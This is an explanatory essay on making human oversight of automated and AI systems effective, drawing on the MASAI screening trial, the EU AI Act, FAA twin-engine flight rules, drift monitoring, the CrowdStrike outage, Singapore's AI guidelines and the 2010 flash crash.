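Reviewers can also focus on cases where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and generally only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this approach cut readings by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, with about the same rate of false alarms.

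Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so the trial also counted cancers that emerged between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that reducing the number of readings did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers.

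In MASAI, the radiologists could see the software's scores and the areas it had marked, so the trial did not test risk-based review alone. That advice may have helped detect the extra cancers more than the way the trial divided the work did. The researchers also used software with a good record on a narrow task, and a person still read every mammogram. An organisation that stopped reviewing its low-risk cases altogether would be going well beyond the evidence.

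If the buyer does nothing else for eight hours, she has 96 seconds for each of her 300 daily orders. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can read at most 120. She might instead read the 60 riskiest orders and a random 20 of the other 240, which would take a little over five hours. The risk score will miss some problems, and nobody would find them without the random sample. Programmers already use AI to decide what to review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% had used it to decide which changes to concentrate on and 13% to choose between pull requests. If the same model writes the code and ranks the risks, it may rate its own mistakes as safe.

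Planted faults could keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance, since people in the 1993 flight experiment watched more closely when the automation's reliability varied. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The wholesaler can largely avoid this loss of trust by telling the buyer that it plants some bad orders, revealing each one as soon as she has decided, and cancelling any she approves. She will then know that the program did not make those errors.

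A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors on the flight task as 48 students working alone, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic to do. Two reviewers who work separately still miss most faults if both are inattentive. If each catches 13.6% of faults and their misses are independent, together they catch about 25%. Each also needs to judge the case before seeing the other's answer, or the second may defer to the first.

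Skitka also tested whether instructions helped. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not affect omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result partly qualifies that conclusion, because training on specific errors seems to reduce commission errors, though not eliminate them.

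In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose making users state their reasons or assumptions before they approve any action that isn't trivial, according to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy. A buyer who must write "we sold 240 boxes last month" before she approves an order for 250 has at least looked up the sales. But people can learn to type stock phrases as easily as they click a button, so reviewers would still need enough time, and few enough cases, to think about each one. They need the same conditions to deal with alerts, which staff at both Knight Capital and Citigroup left unread before costly trading errors.

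### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

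These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Skitka's results suggest that awareness of automation bias will help only a little. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation should work better than the shared screen in Skitka's experiment if both people have time to look.

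Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. Worse, in his view, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when the algorithm fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, as The Straits Times explains, the person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

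Defenders of human oversight can reply that the evidence shows problems with particular kinds of oversight, not with oversight in general. Reviewers do badly when they click through hundreds of requests, but radiologists in the MASAI trial did well with fewer readings and a good division of labour. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, testing and risk management, so a developer cannot lawfully use human review to excuse a defective product. And a reviewer with the power to reverse decisions can be useful even if she rarely notices errors herself, because a rejected job applicant can bring her evidence she never saw, such as a qualification the software misread.

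This reply is a better answer to the claim that human oversight cannot work than to the claim that it can give cover to bad systems. Agencies and companies will be tempted to choose the cheapest arrangement that satisfies the law, and Article 14 does not say what share of errors an overseer must catch. Regulators could ask companies what share their overseers do catch, which a company can estimate by planting faults before it puts a system into use. Without that figure, regulators will find it hard to tell an effective overseer from one who approves six dangerous actions out of seven.

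## Keeping the proof of reliability up to date

Planted faults and random checks measure how well a system worked during the period they covered. It may do worse later because of drift, a change in the system, its inputs or its surroundings that makes its past record less useful for predicting its future behaviour. Suppose the wholesaler lets its purchasing program send small orders by itself in March. In May the developer updates the forecasting model, and in June a supplier starts packing screws in boxes of 200 instead of 100. By August the warehouse staff have noticed that the program orders too little before holidays, so they understate the stock to make it order more. In September the company lets the program buy paint, but the approval still rests on orders from before March.

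The company chooses when to install an update or add a product, so it can test the program first. It doesn't control changes to the pack size, and managers may not know when warehouse staff change how they work. The company will probably discover these changes only by watching the results, so it needs continuous monitoring as well as new tests.

### Twin-engine airliners

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport before the other fails. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces US limits on how far these aircraft can fly from an airport back to 1936. From 1953, they had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine. The FAA calls flights beyond the 60-minute limit extended operations, or ETOPS. As engines became more reliable, it extended the limit to 75 minutes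 in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and 207 in the North Pacific in 2000. It now allows longer distances in some remote regions.

The aircraft and the airline both need approval. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains that a combination of aircraft and engine should normally have 250,000 engine-hours of service behind it. The FAA then divides the number of in-flight engine shutdowns over the past 12 months by the engine-hours in the same period. The main thresholds, including those in the Code of Federal Regulations for reviewing an airline's operations, are:

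| Limit | Highest shutdown rate for the worldwide fleet, per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline normally needs | Airline's own rate that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engine | Above 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | Above 0.03 |
| 207 minutes (North Pacific) | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes | Above 0.03 |

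A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. If the remaining engine is no more likely to fail than usual, its chance of failing during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. At a rate of 0.05, the chance of failure during a two-hour diversion is one in 10,000. The stricter threshold therefore more than offsets the added risk of the extra hour.

But 250,000 hours is not much evidence for such a low rate. An engine with a true rate of 0.02 would average five shutdowns in that time, but an engine with twice that rate could plausibly also have only five. The FAA therefore keeps counting shutdowns after approval. If the worldwide rate rises above the target, it asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

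The FAA is more cautious about punishing a single airline, because one shutdown has a large effect on a small fleet's rate. In its example, 10 aircraft each flying 10 hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown raises the rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps the airline above a limit of 0.01 for a full year. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. If the engines' true rate were half the limit, the small fleet would still have about a 31% chance of exceeding it in any given year, compared with 3% for the large one. The FAA says it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It first expects the airline to investigate and correct the causes. If it finds a systemic problem in how the airline runs these flights, it can shorten their time limit or revoke the approval until the airline fixes the problem.

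Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the lowest engine shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA largely credits the ETOPS rules, because they pushed manufacturers to fix the cause of each shutdown. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft improved too, although the rules did not then cover them. The FAA attributes this to fixes that spread from twin-engine aircraft, but general progress in engine design could have had the same effect.

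Starting with the Boeing 777, the FAA has let manufacturers qualify aircraft without first building up a service record. They must instead pass demanding ground and flight tests and show that they have removed the flaws of earlier designs. Airlines can also shorten their 12 months, for example if they have extensive experience with a related engine. Monitoring after approval matters more for these aircraft because there is less evidence from before approval.

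An approval can also become outdated even when the aircraft hasn't changed. The US military gave up remote airfields such as Adak, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, that airliners had relied on for emergencies. An aircraft flying the same route could then be farther from the nearest usable airfield.

### When the rate misses the danger

In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140, as Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018) reported. Several of these engines had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in others. The FAA acted because of a finding by Rolls-Royce, not because the shutdown rate had crossed a threshold. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), certain compressor blades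 vibrated at high thrust under some conditions, which could crack them.

After losing one engine, pilots normally run the other at its maximum continuous thrust. A long diversion would therefore put the remaining engine in the conditions that damaged its blades. The one in 17,000 estimate assumes that the second engine is no more likely to fail than usual, which was wrong here. Shutdowns in ordinary flight could not show how much the risk increased, because engines rarely have to run at that thrust for hours when both are working.

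The FAA made the order effective the day it was published and gave airlines three days to add the new limits to their flight manuals. It also banned extended operations for aircraft with three of the engine variants. If the FAA had waited for the average rate to rise, it might have acted only after an aircraft lost both engines.

### Detecting a rise in failures

A 12-month average is slow to reveal a new problem because it mixes recent failures with months of good results. A cumulative-sum test reacts sooner by adding up how far recent results exceed an acceptable level. Suppose the buyer checks a random 20 orders a day, or 100 in a working week. About 1% are normally bad, and the wholesaler wants to know quickly if that rises to 3%. Each week it calculates:

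S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of bad orders she finds in week t, and S_t is the running score, which starts at zero. Each week the company subtracts an allowance k, which it sets at 2, halfway between the one bad order it normally expects and the three it fears. While the program works normally, the score tends to fall by one a week but cannot go below zero. At a 3% failure rate, it tends to rise by one a week. The alarm goes off when the score passes a limit h, which is 4 in this example.

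In the following series, the failure rate rises from 1% to 3% at the start of week 7:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders found | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The three bad orders in week 3 are bad luck, and the score soon returns to zero. From week 7 the results are only slightly worse than in week 3, but they stay that way, and the score passes 4 in week 11.

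A lower limit detects the problem sooner but produces more false alarms. The program sends 1,500 orders a week, so at 3% it sends 30 more bad ones each week than it did at 1%:

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms at 1% | Average time to an alarm at 3% | Extra bad orders by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 weeks | 2.5 weeks | About 75 |
| 2 | 3 years | 3.4 weeks | About 100 |
| 4 | 40 years | 5.4 weeks | About 160 |

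The wholesaler should probably choose the lowest limit. It would cause roughly one false alarm a year, which might take the buyer a day to investigate, and it would prevent about 85 bad orders if the program did get worse. An airline that had to cancel its ocean routes after every alarm would want a much higher limit, or a milder first response, such as the review that the FAA requires.

The cumulative sum with a limit of 4 also works better than investigating only after a week with six or more bad orders. That rule would give the wholesaler a false alarm about every 36 years and take more than 12 weeks on average to detect a rise to 3%. The cumulative sum gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the rise in less than half the time.

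The test works best for the size of change it was designed to detect. If the failure rate rises only to 2%, the average week adds nothing to the score, so an alarm could take much longer. The wholesaler could run a second test with a lower k to detect small changes. Neither test works if reviewers stop noticing faults.

### Releasing changes to a few users first

Monitoring detects a bad update after it has begun to cause harm. Developers can limit that harm by giving a new version to perhaps 1% of users, comparing its failures with those of the old version, and expanding to larger groups if it does well. They often call the first step a canary release. Software can restore the old version automatically if crashes or errors pass a set limit.

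A small first group can reveal faults that appear quickly and often. Suppose a new version of the purchasing program handles 5% of the orders, or 75 in a week. If it fails on every order, the company will know within minutes. If it raises the share of bad orders from 1% to 3%, the company has a 90% chance of seeing at least one bad order that week, but the chance would have been 53% with the old version. The company would need a longer trial, a larger group or separate tests to tell the versions apart. The first group also has to resemble the rest. An update that works for a branch that sells only screws may fail at one that also sells paint.

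Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. The new version may already have sent orders that suppliers won't cancel, and a crashed computer may be unable to download the correction. Rolling back can even make matters worse, as it did during Knight Capital's faulty deployment in 2012.

Before any release, developers should rerun the tests that the old version passed to check that the update has not broken anything. They also need tests for whatever has changed, because the old tests may not cover it.

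### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on companies' computers and looks for signs of an attack. According to The Hacker News (2024), an update the company sent out on 19 July 2024 crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use the file that caused the crash.

The update changed data that Falcon reads, not the program itself. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon data files with new rules for spotting attacks, so that it can respond to new threats without releasing a new version. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February it had added a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 pieces of information, although the program supplied only 20. At first this did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st place. But one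 of the rules in the July update checked for a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had made several checks, but none could have found the fault:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All accepted anything in the 21st place |
| Stress test of the new type of rule | The test rule was designed to match any value |
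| Earlier rules of the same type, used on customers' computers | None looked for anything specific in the 21st place |
| Automatic check of the July rules | It assumed the program would supply 21 values |

CrowdStrike also puts each new version of the program through Microsoft's certification tests with the latest rule files at that time, so the tests do not cover rules written later. It released the July rules without first running them in Falcon itself or sending them to a small group of customers.

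CrowdStrike (2024) says it released the July rules because of the earlier stress test, its trust in the automatic check, and the success of previous rules. But those previous rules had never used the faulty part of the program. Even a thousand such successes would have been no better evidence that this part worked, because the zero-failure bound applies only to cases like those already tried.

A staged release would almost certainly have prevented most of the damage. A computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification, so crashes in the first group would soon have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike had a reason to move quickly, since attackers could exploit any delay in sending out new rules, but testing the file on a few hundred computers for an hour would have reduced customers' protection only slightly. By CrowdStrike's own measurements,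 it took until 24 July for more than 97% of Windows machines running Falcon to come back online, and until 29 July for about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the program check that a value exists before reading it. The company now tests every field with specific values and tests each new rule before release. It sends new rules to successively larger groups of computers, pausing to collect data before each expansion, and withdraws them if problems appear. Customers have more control over when and where they receive the rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code.

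CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data rather than code, but they could still change how the program behaved. An AI agent's written instructions, its list of permitted tools and the documents it consults can also change how it behaves. A company that rolls out model updates in stages but lets anyone edit the instructions has left a similar gap.

### Approving future changes in advance

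If every improvement needs fresh approval, a manufacturer may leave a known fault in place rather than go through the process again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, since developers may want to retrain them repeatedly. The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says such a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make to a device, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

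Suppose a company makes software that looks for broken bones on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals. It could require each new version to find at least as many fractures as the last one on a fixed set of 2,000 X-rays, with no more false alarms and no worse results for children. If a version failed, the company would keep the old one. Teaching the software to look for lung cancer would be outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

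California's rules for driverless cars, by contrast, require new approval only for the changes they list. A significant change that nobody anticipated will therefore tend to need approval under the FDA's system but not under California's. The FDA's approach is safer for systems that can change in many ways, though it can delay useful changes that a manufacturer didn't foresee.

A plan also depends on tests that the manufacturer runs itself. If the X-ray company tries 50 retrained versions on the same 2,000 images and releases the best, that version may have done well partly by luck. The company would need to test on new images from time to time to find out. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so it still needs monitoring to detect when a hospital buys a different scanner.

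### AI agents in Singapore's banks

Regulators are beginning to ask for similar controls on AI agents. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

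From October 2027, MAS expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of the AI they use. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the inventory should record each system's approved uses and the people responsible for it. Institutions should also assess each system's risk, considering how much autonomy it has. An up-to-date inventory could reveal that staff are using an agent for unapproved work, for example if a bank's email assistant has started answering complaints about loans. From October 2028, MAS expects institutions to have controls over testing, monitoring and changes to their systems, in proportion to the risk.

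Institutions remain responsible for AI they buy from others. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* says they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside service if they cannot reduce its risks to a level they accept. This matters for agents because a vendor may update the underlying model, and the bank may notice only when the agent's results change. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

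MAS sets principles and lets each institution decide how to meet them. Setting a single failure rate for agents, as the FAA does for engines, would be difficult. An engine shutdown is fairly clear, and manufacturers count shutdowns across every airline that uses the engine. Banks have no comparable definition of an agent's failure, and a bank that sees only its own cases is like an airline with 10 aircraft, where one failure may be bad luck or the start of a trend. If banks that use the same model reported serious failures in the same form, a regulator could combine the reports and detect a problem that no single bank could see.

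## The flash crash of 2010 and failures among interacting programs

A regulator that combined banks' reports could find faults that many AI agents share. It could still miss failures that arise only when programs react to one another, because each program may be working as its owner intended. A failure of this kind happened in American markets on 6 May 2010. The main stock indices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. This was a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes.

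The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary, including most of the timings.

### The order to sell

Investors spent that day worrying that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 2.5%. At 2:32 a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators' staffs did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed.

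A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade that the two sides settle later. The E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and each index point is worth $50. If the contract's price falls from 1,100 to 1,090, someone who sold at 1,100 gains $500 and the buyer loses $500. The fund company owned a large portfolio of shares. If share prices kept falling, its gains on the futures it sold would make up part of the loss. Traders call this a hedge.

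The company could have asked a broker to find buyers or had its own staff enter the orders. Instead, it used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

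The 9% limit was based on trading volume, which counts contracts that have already changed hands, so it could not reliably stop the program from swamping the market. A large seller needs liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, which depends on how many buyers are waiting. If buyers have offered to take 100 contracts at 1,100, another 100 at 1,099 and 100 more at 1,098, someone who sells 50 contracts gets 1,100 for all of them, while someone who sells 300 pushes the price down to 1,098. By 2:30 the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

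### How resale led to more selling

High-frequency traders were probably among the first to buy the fund company's contracts. These firms use programs that trade very often, sometimes holding a contract for only a fraction of a second, to try to make a tiny profit each time. They are useful because ordinary buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, but they don't hold many contracts at once. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May 2010 and the three days before it, and classified the 16 most active short-term accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts handled about a third of the volume on the first three days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days.

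After the sale began, high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing for buyers with the fund company's program. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those four minutes, and the price fell about 3%. As volume rose, the program sold faster, although long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose other people always trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. In its first minute it sells 900. If long-term investors buy these directly, this adds only 900 to the volume, and the program's sales level off just below 1,000 a minute. If each contract instead changes hands six times before an investor keeps it, the 900 contracts add 5,400 to the volume, and the program sells 1,386 in the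 next minute.

| Minute | Program's sales if each contract changes hands once | Six times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,055 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | No limit |

If V_t is the volume in minute t and each contract changes hands m times, then:

V_t = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V_(t−1)

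Volume levels off when 0.09 × m is less than 1. Once m exceeds about 11, the product is more than 1 and volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops it. Demand from long-term investors is the same in every column of the table. The program sells more only because it counts resales as new demand.

Real trading was less regular than this, but the mechanism probably mattered. In the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that the jump in volume from rapid resale sped up the fund company's sale and probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

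The resale peaked between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holding. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. In those 15 seconds the price fell another 1.7%, to 1,056, and the waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

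### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The safeguard responds to stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level. When the price is falling, one stop order to sell can push it down to the level that sets off the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, the exchange's computer pauses trading. During the pause, people can still enter, change or cancel orders. The computer then restarts trading with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

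Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving people time to enter the orders that led to the recovery, and the regulators' staffs also thought it had helped. The timing supports this view, though buyers might have come anyway once the contracts were that cheap.

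The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, yet prices rose during those roughly six minutes because buyers had returned. This makes it hard to blame the crash on the sale alone.

### Why some shares kept falling

By then the fall had spread to shares, partly through arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between two prices for much the same thing. Suppose a trader can buy futures at 1,080 while the shares in the index sell for the equivalent of 1,090. If she buys the futures and sells the shares, she gains about 10 points once the prices meet again, whichever way the market moves. When many traders do this, the two prices move together, and on 6 May their trades pulled shares down towards the futures. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, lost more than 6%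 between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

Early figures from the SEC (2010) compare prices at several points in the afternoon with the previous day's close:

| | 2:00 | 2:40 | 2:45–2:47 | 3:00 | 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini | −1.8% | −4.4% | −9.2% | −5.1% | −3.5% |
| SPY | −1.8% | −4.5% | −10.1% | −5.1% | −3.4% |
| Dow | −1.5% | −3.9% | −9.2% | −5.0% | −3.3% |

Some individual shares did far worse than these averages, because many of the firms that normally stood ready to trade them had stopped. Their programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the prices were data errors, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether some disaster had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume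 had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual shares.

Sell orders kept arriving, including many stop orders from ordinary investors. In some shares the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", which firms posted at absurd prices such as one cent because the rules required them to quote something. An investor who had asked to sell at the best available price could therefore receive one cent a share. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, report that Accenture fell to one cent while Sotheby's traded at $100,000. But over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

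Pauses therefore seem to have helped the futures market and harmed the share market. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and let them return together. When a trading firm paused by itself, it removed its own buy orders but left everyone else's sell orders in place. Suppose an investor wants to sell 5,000 shares and ten firms will each buy 1,000. If one firm leaves, the investor can still sell all 5,000, but if eight leave, he can sell only 2,000. A safeguard may be reasonable for one firm but make the market less safe when many firms use it.

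After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had taken place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor who had sold a $100 share for $35 got it back, but one who had sold at $45 did not. The prospect of cancellation can also drive away the buyers that a falling market needs. If a firm buys 1,000 shares at $35 and resells them at $80, and the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. Buying them at $100 would cost it $20,000 more than it received from the resale.

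### The dispute over causes

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The staffs' report nevertheless treated the fund company's sale as central, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* found several people in the markets who did not believe the sale had caused the crash.

CME Group agreed with them, describing the sale as legitimate hedging and pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. It maintained that its markets had "functioned properly" throughout. The exchange had a reputation to protect, but its figures are consistent with the official ones. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange that May, had given the same daily total.

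The comparison with volume is weak evidence, because volume counts the same contract again each time someone resells it. A better comparison uses net purchases and sales by investors who meant to keep their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the net sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts, while the net buyers bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, which was over two-fifths of the selling and more than the gap of about 30,000. Subtracting its sales would leave enough buyers for the rest, but this overstates its effect, since some of the buyers presumably came only because prices had fallen. The sale was still clearly large for that market at that moment.

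Nanex, a firm that sells market data, defended the program on other grounds, arguing that it waited for buyers to accept its price and never sold at whatever price they were offering. Baxter and Cartlidge treat this argument as conclusive. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study of the sale, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, which found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which immediately accept the best available price. Baxter and Cartlidge also say the regulators partly blamed "fat fingers", or a trader who pressed the wrong button, but the regulators' staffs in fact described a deliberate sale.

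The role of high-frequency traders is harder to judge. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, both on the three ordinary days and during the crash. Slower short-term traders normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

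Selling 2,000 contracts in a few minutes does little harm when many buyers are waiting, but much more when there are hardly any. All the short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. This fits an economic theory in which traders keep their holdings small because being always ready to trade is costly. A sudden rush of sellers can then cause a crash without any bad news about the companies.

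However, the paper is not an independent check on the official report. The staffs based part of their account of the E-Mini on the paper's first version, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

In 2015, British police arrested another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded E-Minis from London. According to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*, the CFTC said he had contributed to the crash. The case concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. For example, a spoofer might offer to sell 2,000 contracts slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like a rush of sellers and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels his offer. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced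 him to a year of home detention.

In response to Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but that it would look at any new information. Its summary of the regulators' view is hard to reconcile with their report, which traces the crash to a sale of futures. Sarao's orders may have made other traders more reluctant to buy. But the charges covered many other days when no such crash followed, so his spoofing was probably at most one cause among several.

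Most plausibly, the sale set off the crash in a market that had already lost more than half of its waiting buyers, and rapid resale and simultaneous withdrawals made the fall much deeper. How much each contributed is still uncertain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale, the high-frequency traders or Sarao.

### How sound programs fail together

The harm in the flash crash came from the way automated actions combined, and it did not require a faulty program. The fund company's program sold at the rate its instructions allowed. High-frequency traders' programs kept their holdings small, the safeguards at other firms stopped trading when prices jumped, and stop orders sold when they were supposed to.

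Several factors made the programs dangerous in combination. They watched the same prices and volumes, so one change reached all of them at about the same time. Many followed similar rules, and each response altered the prices and volumes that the others were watching. They acted too fast for anyone to intervene between steps. When conditions worsened, many of the participants that usually steadied the market withdrew together.

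Speed may be the least essential of these, because the same thing can happen slowly. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 boxes of screws a week and ten wholesalers each order 1,000. Each wholesaler has a purchasing program that raises its next order by 20% whenever the factory delivers less than 95% of the last one. One week a machine breaks down and the factory delivers only 90% of each order. The machine is working again by the next week, but the ten programs now order a total of 12,000 boxes. The factory can deliver only 83% of that, so the programs then order 14,400, of which it can deliver 69%. The shortage appears to be getting worse, although the factory has recovered and customers are buying no more screws than before.

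If only one wholesaler had used the program, its larger order would have raised the total to 10,200 boxes. The factory would have delivered 98% of that, and the program would have stopped raising its orders. A trial at that wholesaler would have shown that the rule works well. Ten such trials, held one at a time, would all have gone well without revealing what would happen when all ten programs ran together.

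The high-frequency traders had a similar record. Their behaviour on 3, 4 and 5 May would have given a reviewer no reason for concern, and they behaved in much the same way on 6 May, but the market around them had changed. A program's record depends partly on the other programs in the market, so a new competitor or a new version of someone else's software can weaken the evidence for a program that has not changed.

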